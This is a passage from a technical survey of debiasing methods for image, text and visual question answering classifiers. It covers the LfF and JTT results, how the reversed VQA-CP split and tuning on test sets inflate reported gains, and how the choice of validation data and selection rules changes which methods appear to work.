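| Strong and common | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Strong but rare | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
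| Weak and rare | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

LfF helped only when the cue was strong and common. In the other three cases it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, including when there was no shortcut to remove. When the cue was strong but rare, accuracy fell even on the conflicting digits, from 85.2% to 58.0%. Three related methods also did worse than standard training whenever the cue was rare, both on the digits and on a set of small photographs with added distortions.

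Kuang and colleagues keep the helper from learning the task by cutting each of its training pictures into patches and shuffling them. This destroys the shape of the digit but leaves its colour, so the helper can learn little except the cue. With this change, LfF nearly matched standard training when the cue was rare and still beat it when the cue was common. Users don't have to know the cue, but they do have to know what kind of feature the task depends on. Shuffling would be a bad choice if the task were to recognise a texture, because the helper could still learn the task.

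The large failures come from datasets that Kuang and colleagues constructed to resemble real ones, and the results on real data are milder. On MultiNLI, where the cue is rare, JTT lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% but lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%, a gain of only 1.8 points in worst-group accuracy for each point of average accuracy lost. Shuffling the pictures for JTT's first network raised average accuracy to 86.9% and worst-group accuracy to 81.6%, or 4.1 points gained per point lost. Group DRO, which uses the cue labels, reached 92.0% on average and 91.5% for the worst group, or about 12 points gained per point lost.

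## Gains from tuning on the biased test set in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model gets a picture and a question about it and picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. The shortcut cue is the opening of the question. In an early version of the standard dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", so a model could often answer correctly without using the picture.

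Debiasing methods have raised accuracy on VQA-CP, the main biased test for this task, by more than 20 points. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed that such gains can come from exploiting how the test set was made and from tuning on it. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

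### How VQA-CP reverses the answers

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made VQA-CP ("CP" stands for "changing priors") by re-splitting existing data. For the version most papers use, they merged VQA v2's training and validation questions, then grouped them by their opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if the dog is black and the plate is white.

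Each group went entirely into either the training set or the test set. The procedure was also designed so that the words in the test questions and answers would appear in the training set, to keep the test from depending on unfamiliar words. The training set had about 438,000 questions and the test set about 220,000.

Since no group is in both sets, the most common training answer for a question type is almost never right in the test set. A program that always gives that answer scores 32.1% on VQA v2 but 8.8% on VQA-CP, and it would score zero on VQA-CP if the annotators had always agreed. The test set therefore nearly reverses the training set, so if "yes" is the usual answer to a question type in training, "no" is the usual answer in the test set.

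VQA-CP was released without a validation set. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, explain that a validation set would need different answer frequencies from both the training and test sets, which is "ill-defined" for yes/no questions. If "yes" dominates one set and "no" the other, there is no third answer to dominate the validation set. They tried a small range of settings for their own method and reported the best result.

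Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, held out a tenth of the training questions to decide when to stop training, but they acknowledged choosing their final models on the test set. They reasoned that debiasing lowers accuracy on questions like those in the training set, so choosing on the held-out questions would favor models with too little debiasing. They hoped someone would introduce a standard validation set.

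### Random answers that beat trained models

Teney, Kafle and colleagues criticise researchers for designing methods around the known split, choosing models on the test set, and measuring clean accuracy only after retraining on a different dataset.

To measure how much a method can gain from knowing how the data was split, they wrote a program that ignores the picture. It calculates how frequently each answer occurs for each question type in the training set, then draws answers at random with probabilities proportional to 1 divided by that frequency. If "yes" is right for 80% of the training questions of some type and "no" for 20%, the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "yes" and 1/0.2 = 5 for "no", so the program answers "no" 80% of the time.

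The table gives accuracy in percent. "Held-out" is an ordinary test set of 8,000 questions taken out of VQA-CP's training data. The last column shows results for a second copy of each model, trained and tested on VQA v2. The "standard" model is UpDn, a widely used VQA network, and the last two rows add a regulariser explained below.

| Model | Held-out, all | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | VQA v2, retrained |
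|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| Random, training frequencies | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 32.0 |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Standard, top answer removed | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Regulariser, weight 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| Regulariser, weight 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 57.2 |

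Answers drawn at random from inverted frequencies scored 83.3% on the yes/no test questions, compared with 43.0% for the standard model and 72.8% for the best of the nine published results that Teney, Kafle and colleagues list. Blocking the standard model's top answer raised its yes/no score to 82.4%. On questions whose answer is a number, the random answers scored 49.3% and the best published method 31.1%.

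Nobody would want to use either program, but published methods relied on some of the same information. Learned-mixin, for instance, used the answer frequencies for each question type as its cue-only model, and another method used the question-type labels that had determined the split.

A method can legitimately use knowledge of a cue, as many in the previous sections do. But a reversed test set rewards a model for contradicting the cue, which is different from ignoring it. In the earlier two-signal example, a rule that always contradicts the cue would get 5% on ordinary data but 95% on reversed data, 10 points more than the rule that follows the task feature.

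### The random-image regulariser

Of the baselines that Teney, Kafle and colleagues built, the random-image regulariser is the closest to published methods. During training, the model sees each question twice, once with its own picture and once with a picture from another question. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}(\text{question, own picture}) + \lambda\,P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question, random picture}),$$

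added up over the training questions. The idea is that a model with the wrong picture has no good reason to give the right answer, so any confidence in that answer must come from the question alone. The weight λ sets how strongly training punishes this confidence.

The penalty can push the model past ignorance, however. Take a question type with two possible answers, where "yes" is right for a share *r* of the training questions. If the model says "yes" with probability *u* whenever the picture is uninformative, the average penalty is

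$$r\,u + (1-r)(1-u).$$

With *r* = 0.9 the penalty is 0.1 + 0.8*u*, which is smallest at *u* = 0, so the model minimises it by always saying "no" rather than by being undecided. With *r* = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 whatever the model does, so it does not affect the balance between "yes" and "no".

At weight 12, accuracy on the biased test rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, above all nine published results. But the same model's clean accuracy on the held-out questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%.

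On yes/no questions, the standard model got 79.5% right on the held-out set and 43.0% on the test set. The model trained at weight 12 got 64.2% right on the held-out set and 83.9% on the test set. A model that ignored the opening of the question should do about equally well on both. The weight-12 model did almost 20 points better on the test set, where the usual answer was wrong, so it had probably learned to avoid the usual answer.

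Anyone who picks the weight by overall test accuracy will choose 12 over 5, although weight 5 loses less clean accuracy and does better on "other" questions. Tuning on the test set is riskier here than with an ordinary test set, because the settings that suit a reversed test can differ greatly from those that suit the training distribution. Teney, Kafle and colleagues followed the practice they criticise and reported each model at its best point on the test set. This makes the comparison with published methods fairer, but it makes their own test scores somewhat too high as well.

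### What retraining hides

Most papers measured clean accuracy by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and testing that copy on VQA v2's validation set. They could not use the copy trained on VQA-CP, because VQA-CP's training set contains some of the same questions. By this measure, the regulariser at weight 12 lowers clean accuracy from 59.9% to 57.2%, a loss of 2.7 points, compared with 10.5 points when the same trained copy is tested on both test sets.

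The two figures differ because the regulariser behaves differently on the two training sets. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. In the formula above, *r* is then close to 0.5, and the model has little imbalance to exploit by predicting the rarer answer. The retrained copy is fairly accurate, but it is a different model from the one that scored 55.4% on the biased test.

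Some losses in clean accuracy remain after retraining. Grand and Belinkov trained their model so that a second network could not work out the answer from the model's representation of the question. Clean accuracy fell from 67.8% to 56.9% on their held-out questions, and from 63.3% to 51.9% after retraining on VQA v2, a loss of about 11 points in both cases. They found that their debiased models often ignored important words in the question, which would lower accuracy on balanced data too. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported a loss of only 3 points on VQA v2 for the same technique. Grand and Belinkov suspect that implementation details explain the difference.

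### Why "other" questions are more informative

VQA papers report accuracy separately for yes/no questions, number questions and all "other" questions, such as "What color is the plate?" The "other" questions have so many plausible answers that guessing rarely works, and the random program with inverted frequencies scored 0.02% on them.

The accuracies in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% are number questions and 56% are "other". At weight 12, the regulariser gained 16.6 points overall. Yes/no questions contributed about 11.9 of these points, number questions about 4.5, and "other" questions 0.1.

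Teney, Kafle and colleagues also trained and tested models on "other" questions alone. The regulariser did best there at weight 4, raising biased accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% and lowering clean accuracy from 59.1% to 56.9%. This looks like an ordinary but poor trade-off, and three earlier methods did better. One gained 4.7 points on the biased test and lost 0.8 on the clean one, and the other two improved both accuracies by 1 to 3 points. Teney and van den Hengel, who co-wrote the critique, had helped to develop all three methods, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

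They recommend that researchers who use VQA-CP should:

- test the same trained model on both kinds of data, holding out 8,000 random training questions for the clean test, as Teney and van den Hengel (2019), in *Actively Seeking and Learning from Live Data*, had already done for validation
- base their analysis on "other" questions, and train on those alone if they like
- tune baselines as carefully as the new method, and average small differences over several seeds
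- check that a regulariser's effect grows with its weight.

Following this advice shows the loss of clean accuracy, but not how to choose the regulariser's weight. On "other" questions, held-out accuracy was highest without the regulariser, so choosing the weight by that measure would have set it to zero.

### Whether later work changed

Later work adopted these practices only in part. Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, held out 8,000 training questions. Their method trains a model to combine what it learns from the correct labels and from a debiased teacher. In its best case for clean accuracy, it scored 63.4% on VQA v2, slightly above the 63.1% that the model scored without debiasing, and they describe this as achieving the best of both worlds. But that comparison uses retrained copies of the models. On the held-out questions, the method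 scored 60.0%, and they give no score for the model without debiasing. In the two earlier studies, standard models with other designs scored 64.7% and 67.8% on held-out questions.

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng et al., 2022) reviewed 16 debiasing methods and marked 14 as choosing models on the test set. One of the two exceptions is the method of Grand and Belinkov, although they say they also chose models on the test set. At least five of the methods were published after the critique, and all five had all three faults.

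Si and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, VQA-VS, which keeps the training data in their natural proportions and has an ordinary validation set for choosing models. Each of its nine biased test sets contains questions whose answers are unusual given a particular cue. One of these cues is the question type, as in VQA-CP. The table gives accuracy in percent. LPF gives less weight to training questions that are easy to answer from the question alone, and SSL trains on mismatched pictures and questions, much like the random-image regulariser.

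| Model | VQA-CP test | VQA-VS, question type | VQA-VS, mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (UpDn) | 41.6 | 32.4 | 46.8 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.0 | 33.4 | 45.9 |
| LPF, strong setting | 55.7 | 28.5 | 43.3 |
| SSL | 57.6 | 31.4 | 45.6 |

Gains of 10 to 16 points on VQA-CP shrank to 1 point or became losses on nine new test sets, even for the same cue. A weaker setting of LPF scored lower on VQA-CP (52.1%) but higher on the new sets (45.0%), so tuning on VQA-CP would have selected the worse model for them.

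The choice of validation data explains some of this. SSL beat the standard model by 0.2 points on average when Si and colleagues chose models on the biased test sets, but was 1.2 points worse when they used the ordinary validation set. This 1.4-point difference is small compared with SSL's 16-point gain on VQA-CP, which suggests that most of the gain depended on the reversed split.

*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced another alternative, GQA-OOD, which has a validation set with unusual answers and leaves the training data unaltered. But the survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) finds that few studies used such datasets. It lists VQA-CP's missing validation set as a weakness, yet still compares methods by their accuracy on the VQA-CP test set and on VQA v2. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention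 and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for bias in VQA.

The old practice was still in use in October 2026. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.8% to 61.9%. They compared seven weights for one part of their loss function by VQA-CP accuracy, which ranged from 41.4% to 60.0%, and called the highest-scoring weight the best. Clean accuracy, again measured on VQA v2, fell from 63.5% to 58.1%. They discuss this drop and point out that many papers leave it out.

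If the mix of questions is the same as before, "other" questions contributed only about 2.4 points of the method's 22.2-point gain. With UpDn, the method scored 89.2% on yes/no questions in VQA-CP but 72.4% in VQA v2, where standard UpDn scores 81.2%. Such different results are hard to explain unless the method also benefits from the reversed answers. The result with LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, is more encouraging. There the method gained 14.6 points on "other" questions and lost 1.4 points on VQA v2, so guessing on yes/no and number questions can't explain the whole improvement.

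## How the choice of validation data changes reported gains

Even researchers who never tune on the test set can change a debiasing method's reported gain by choosing different validation data. As with Verma's fake-news classifiers, using the cue raises a model's score on ordinary validation data, because the cue predicts the label there too. The table shows scores, in percent, for the three invented models from earlier under four selection rules. The cue is still right in 95% of ordinary examples. Model A is 98% accurate on aligned examples and 60% on conflicting ones, B is 92% and 88% accurate, and C is 75% accurate on both.

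| Selection rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on ordinary data | 96.1 | 91.8 | 75 |
| Average on balanced data | 79 | 90 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy | 74.4 | 90.0 | 75 |
| Lower of aligned and conflicting accuracy | 60 | 88 | 75 |

A ranks first by average accuracy on ordinary data, and B ranks first by the other three rules. Suppose a debiasing method produces A with some settings and B with others. Tuning it for average accuracy on ordinary data selects A, so the method appears to do nothing.

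Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, describe a second problem, deciding when to stop training. As they trained an image network on Waterbirds, its accuracy on conflicting validation pictures kept rising for a while as its accuracy on aligned pictures fell, which temporarily lowered the average. Stopping when average accuracy declines could therefore end training just as the network is becoming less dependent on the background.

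Balanced or group-labeled validation data avoid both problems, but they give the researcher information about the test. Someone has to know what the cue is and either annotate it or collect data in which it doesn't predict the label. This can be a lot of information. In Waterbirds, roughly 600 of the 1,200 or so validation pictures are conflicting, compared with only 240 pictures in the training set. Even an unweighted average over those validation pictures favours robust models, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weight the pictures to match the training mix when they compute average accuracy.

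### Tuning on average or worst-group accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO in both ways. Like the other two, CVaR DRO needs no cue labels in training. It minimises the average loss over a fixed share of the training examples, the ones with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
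|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Tuning on average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the three methods' worst-group accuracy by 14 to 53 points. All three then did worse than Liu and colleagues' standard training, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison is unfair to them, though, because the standard model was tuned on worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' standard model with default settings is a closer match, at 60.0% and 41.1%. JTT tuned on average accuracy scores 2.5 points higher than that model on Waterbirds and half a point lower on CelebA.

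Liu and colleagues found that tuning on average accuracy typically selected longer training and weaker penalties on large parameters. Such settings had also made group DRO fail on CelebA because they let the network fit every training image.

Idrissi and colleagues found the same effect for seven training methods, including some that use cue labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The right-hand column is their best results minus the losses they report.

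| Training | Selected on worst group | Selected on average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Label reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Label subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

The selection rule changes the ranking of methods as well as their scores. Group DRO scores 1.7 points higher than group subsampling under one rule and 2.8 points lower under the other. JTT goes from slightly better than standard training to 3.5 points worse.

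In the same table, standard training reached 73.5% with group labels only in the validation data. Group DRO reached 65.6% when every training example had a group label but models were selected by average accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for selecting models than for training them.

Group subsampling lost the least, probably because it depends least on well-chosen settings. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with weak regularisation (a small penalty on large parameters and no early stopping), worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling and by 6.5 to 12 points for the other methods.

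The effect of the selection rule also depends on the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, compared selecting by average validation accuracy with selecting by the harmonic mean from the first table, which they call the Align-Conflict score. They averaged results over nine training methods, including standard training. On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting training examples, selecting by the harmonic mean raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 32.0% to 41.3%. With 20% conflicting examples, it made almost no difference (91.3% with either rule). On a version of Waterbirds with 5% conflicting pictures, it raised accuracy from 66.3% to 72.6%.

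However, on a set of faces in which gender is the cue for age, selecting models by the average or by the harmonic mean gave nearly the same balanced accuracy (74.4% and 74.3%), even with 0.5% conflicting pictures. Presumably, the settings that suited aligned faces were about as good for conflicting ones, so both rules selected similar models.

### Seven methods with the same tuning rule

Results from different papers are hard to compare if the methods were tuned differently. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) therefore tuned seven debiasing methods and standard training by the same measure, mean-group accuracy on validation data or its nearest equivalent. They also used the same network design for all methods on each dataset.

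Five of the methods need cue labels in training. Besides group reweighting and group DRO, they are:

- RUBi, which gives less weight to examples that a cue-only model can solve
- Learning Not to Learn (LNL), which penalises the network if a second network can read the cue from its representation
- IRMv1, which looks for a representation on which one classifier suits every group.

The other two, LfF and spectral decoupling, need no cue labels. Spectral decoupling penalises outputs far from a fixed value, so that one easy feature does not dominate the prediction.

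One of the three datasets, Biased MNIST, is new. Each picture is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell, and the task is to name the digit. Each picture also contains seven cues: the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. Each cue matches the digit in 70% of training pictures and 10% of test pictures, the rate expected by chance for ten digits.

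The second dataset is CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour. The third is GQA-OOD, the visual question answering benchmark that leaves its training data unaltered. Its score is the mean of two accuracies, one on questions with common answers and one on questions with rare answers.

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. For methods that need cue labels, the Biased MNIST figure is an average over seven experiments, each with labels for a different cue. The GQA-OOD figure is an average over four ways of defining the groups.

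| Training | Cue labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRMv1 | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| LfF | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

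No method did best on all three datasets. LfF was 14.6 points better than standard training on Biased MNIST and 2.5 points worse on CelebA. Three of the five methods that use cue labels gained 7 or 8 points on CelebA, but all five did worse than standard training on the other two datasets. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that these methods can't handle several cues at once, and they recommend more research on methods that don't need cue labels.

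The averages hide experiments in which methods with cue labels beat standard training. RUBi did so in four of its seven Biased MNIST experiments. It scored 49.5% with labels for the distractors' colour but 24.0% with labels for the digit's colour. Its settings may not have suited every experiment, because Shrestha and colleagues tuned the methods in a single run with labels for the distractors' shape and used the same settings for all seven cues. On GQA-OOD, group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups, 2.1 points above standard training, but only 19.4% with 133,328 groups.

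On Biased MNIST, a network trained with group reweighting resembled Model C, with a small accuracy gap but low accuracy. Under standard training, accuracy was 74.6% when the digit's colour was aligned and 38.7% when it was conflicting. Group reweighting with labels for the digit's colour reduced the gap from 36 points to 4, but only by lowering both accuracies, to 22.8% and 19.0%. The network still relied on other cues, such as the background colour. Its accuracy was 48.6% when that colour was aligned and 16.1% when it was conflicting.

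### What the CelebA gains consist of

On CelebA, the methods that raised accuracy on blond people lowered it on everyone else. The last column of the next table weights each group by its share of the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Blond men | Blond women | Other men | Other women | Group mean | Training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.8 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 95.9 | 80.3 | 95.1 |
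| Group reweighting | 77.8 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| RUBi | 68.9 | 89.1 | 96.6 | 94.3 | 87.2 | 94.3 |
| Spectral decoupling | 73.3 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 92.5 |

Shrestha and colleagues say the methods shift a network's predictions towards one hair colour without making it better at recognising that colour. But the shift could happen because the network relies less on gender or because it calls everyone blond more often. It should be possible to tell these apart, since relying less on gender should change the predictions more for men than for women.

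To check this, we can measure how strongly a model leans towards "blond" within each gender, using the probit function Φ<sup>−1</sup> as before:

$$\text{lean} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on blond}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on others})\right].$$

A model trained the standard way has a lean of −1.32 for men and −0.39 for women, a difference of 0.93, so it is much more biased against labeling men blond. Group DRO reduces the difference to 0.29. Spectral decoupling changes the leans to −0.59 and +0.33, but the difference barely changes, at 0.91.

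Spectral decoupling therefore got the highest group mean while treating men and women about as differently as standard training did. It became somewhat better at distinguishing blond hair from other hair, but most of its gain came from predicting "blond" more often for everyone. Its CelebA settings include a separate target value for each hair colour, which makes such a shift easy. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, and each method ran only once on CelebA, so small differences in lean are weak evidence, but the difference between 0.29 and 0.91 is large enough to matter to anyone who selects models by mean-group accuracy.

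### Varying the tuning distribution

Shrestha and colleagues also tested what happens when the validation data have a different mix of groups. If *p<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s share of the data and Acc<sub>g</sub> the model's accuracy on that group, they define

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}.$$

At α = 1, the weighted accuracy is ordinary average accuracy, and at α = 0 it is mean-group accuracy. Values above 1 exaggerate the imbalance in the training data, and negative values reverse it. On CelebA, blond men account for 0.02% of the total weight at α = 2, 0.9% at α = 1, 25% at α = 0 and 91% at α = −1.

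When the two groups are aligned and conflicting examples, the preferred model changes from Model B to Model A at α ≈ 0.52. In the CelebA table, standard training scores highest at α = 1 and spectral decoupling at α = 0.

Shrestha and colleagues trained nine models per method with different step sizes and penalties on large parameters. For each of seven values of α from −1 to 2, they used Acc(α) on the validation data to select one of the nine, then measured its test accuracy. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for group reweighting, group DRO and RUBi, three of the methods that had gained the most. It varied least for LNL and IRMv1, but neither improved on standard training. A method can be insensitive to the validation data because none of its settings has much effect.

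On Biased MNIST, by contrast, the same step size and penalty worked best for nearly every method, and other settings lowered accuracy on both aligned and conflicting pictures. Because the same settings are best for both kinds of picture, the mix of groups in the validation data matters much less.

LfF was also sensitive to a setting, called *q* in the earlier description and γ by Shrestha and colleagues, that controls how strongly its helper network concentrates on easy examples. Nam and colleagues had fixed it at 0.7 without explaining how they chose their models. Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce the published CelebA results with that value, which gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on the other groups. A value of 0.1 gave the best mean accuracy across groups, but only 46.1% on blond men.

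The value that appears best therefore depends on the selection rule. A rule that gives blond men nearly all the weight, as α = −1 does, would select 0.7 over 0.1. Liu and colleagues tuned the same setting on worst-group accuracy and chose 0.5 for both image datasets and 0.00001 for CivilComments. As the setting approaches zero, the helper's loss approaches the ordinary loss, so the value chosen for CivilComments practically switches off the part of LfF meant to exaggerate the cue.

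### Selection without group labels

If nobody knows the cue, researchers need a selection rule based on information they do have. The simplest candidate is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the labels:

$$\text{worst-class} = \min_y\, \text{Acc}_y.$$

The CelebA results suggest that worst-class accuracy, which needs no gender labels, could stand in for mean-group accuracy when comparing methods. Weighting men and women by their shares of the training data gives a worst-class accuracy of 81.0% for standard training, 87.9% for RUBi, 88.3% for group reweighting, 91.0% for group DRO and 92.1% for spectral decoupling. The methods rank in the same order by mean-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, however, would put group DRO first and spectral decoupling third, a difference that both of the other measures miss.

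Worst-class accuracy works here because blond hair is rare and most of the standard model's errors are on that label. If the labels were equally common and the cue caused as many errors on each, every label's accuracy would equal the overall average, so Model A would have a worst-class accuracy of 96.1% and beat Model B again.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, replace the missing cue labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased model. If there are *K* labels, they divide the validation data into *K*² cells, one for each combination of correct label *y* and biased prediction *b*, and average the accuracy over the cells:

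$$\text{BalAcc} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b}\text{Acc}_{y,b}.$$

For tasks with few labels, they use the lowest accuracy over the cells instead. Suppose the biased model classifies every bird on water as a waterbird and every bird on land as a landbird. The four cells are then the four real groups. For example, the landbirds classified as waterbirds are the landbirds on water. But if the biased model is always right, only the cells with *y* = *b* contain any examples. The rule then separates examples only by label, so it is no better than worst-class accuracy or a simple average over the labels.

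The rule therefore needs a biased model that misclassifies mainly the pictures that conflict with the shortcut. Tsirigotis and colleagues first train a network on unlabeled pictures and then fit a linear classifier to its features, which is too simple to memorise the training set. They compared the rule's score with balanced test accuracy over many settings, using small photographs with added distortions, 1% of them conflicting. The correlation was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89), compared with 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when they trained the whole biased network on labeled pictures. The two intervals overlap slightly, and a correlation of 0.82 still leaves about a third of the variation in test accuracy unexplained.

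Tsirigotis and colleagues used the rule to tune a debiasing method that also relies on the biased model's predictions. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. That is about the same as JTT on Waterbirds and 5 points better on CelebA, although JTT was tuned with group labels. Both the training method and the selection rule were new, so these results don't show how much the rule contributed. The paper also lists standard training, at 72.6% and 47.2%, as a baseline without validation labels. But those figures come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned on worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels.

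### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure how much a method loses when nobody can select models by group. Their *price of unawareness* is

$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\max_{\gamma}\,\text{WGA}(\gamma)}{\text{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{avg}})},$$

where WGA(γ) is worst-group test accuracy with settings γ, and γ<sub>avg</sub> are the settings with the highest average validation accuracy. A price of 1 means that selecting by average accuracy found the most robust model available. In Liu and colleagues' results, JTT's price would be at least 86.7/62.5, or 1.4, on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA. LfF's would be at least 1.8 and 3.2.

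Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran their own search over settings with smaller networks and 15% of CelebA's training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the settings chosen by average accuracy, its mean over all settings, and its value for the best setting. The "best" figures are approximate because they are the selected accuracy multiplied by the reported ratio of best to selected accuracy. MaskTune hides the parts of each picture that a standard network relies on most, then trains the network further.

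| Training | Waterbirds, selected | Waterbirds, mean | Waterbirds, best | CelebA, selected | CelebA, mean | CelebA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.9 | 27.2 | 46 | 34.8 | 24.5 | 35 |
| LfF | 51.1 | 51.7 | 68 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 67 |
| JTT | 44.5 | 49.6 | 60 | 37.8 | 41.1 | 47 |
| MaskTune | 35.7 | 46.8 | 54 | 37.0 | 29.9 | 40 |

JTT would have beaten standard training by about 14 points on Waterbirds with its best setting, but it was no better with the setting chosen by average accuracy. In five of the six comparisons for the debiasing methods, selecting by average accuracy gave a less robust model than picking a setting at random would on average. The same selection method helped standard training a lot.

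The ratio does not show how high the accuracies are, so it should be read alongside them. Standard training on CelebA has a ratio of almost exactly 1, but its worst-group accuracy is 35%. On an artificial task with coloured digits, LfF has a ratio of 5.3, but even its best setting reaches about 16%. The numerator is also a maximum over noisy test results, which makes the ratio somewhat too high. But the search for the debiasing methods kept the step size and the penalty on large parameters at the values selected for standard training. A wider search might have found better models and given a higher ratio.

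Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose TAB, a method with no extra settings, so its price is 1 by definition. TAB records how each training picture's loss changes during training, splits each label's pictures into two clusters based on these histories, and repeats pictures from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA, 11 and 5 points above standard training.

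Group DRO, which had cue labels in training but also selected its settings by average accuracy, reached 68.5% and 85.7%. On CelebA, even the best standard model here scored only 35%, far below group DRO, which seems to contradict Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion that group labels matter most for selection. However, group labels in the validation data help only if the search includes a good model. This search probably included no robust standard models, because every run stopped training according to average accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues could choose from 50 combinations of settings and, for each one, any pass through the data.

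### Noise in small validation sets

Group labels don't help much if the smallest validation group has very few examples. If a model's true accuracy on that group is 70% and the group has 50 examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. Now suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that are all equally good. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting would look about 12 points better than it is.

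In practice the errors are not independent, because every setting is scored on the same 50 examples. If those examples are easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect which setting is chosen. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the top score would overstate that setting's accuracy by about 8.6 points.

A separate test set removes this exaggeration from the reported accuracy, but it can't correct a bad choice of setting. Suppose two settings have true accuracies of 75% and 70%. With 50 validation examples and independent errors, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of 8.9 points, so the worse setting scores higher about 29% of the time. With more settings, the best one is even less likely to be selected. Noisy selection therefore tends to hide real gains in a fair comparison, and creates false ones only if researchers report the score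 they used for selection.

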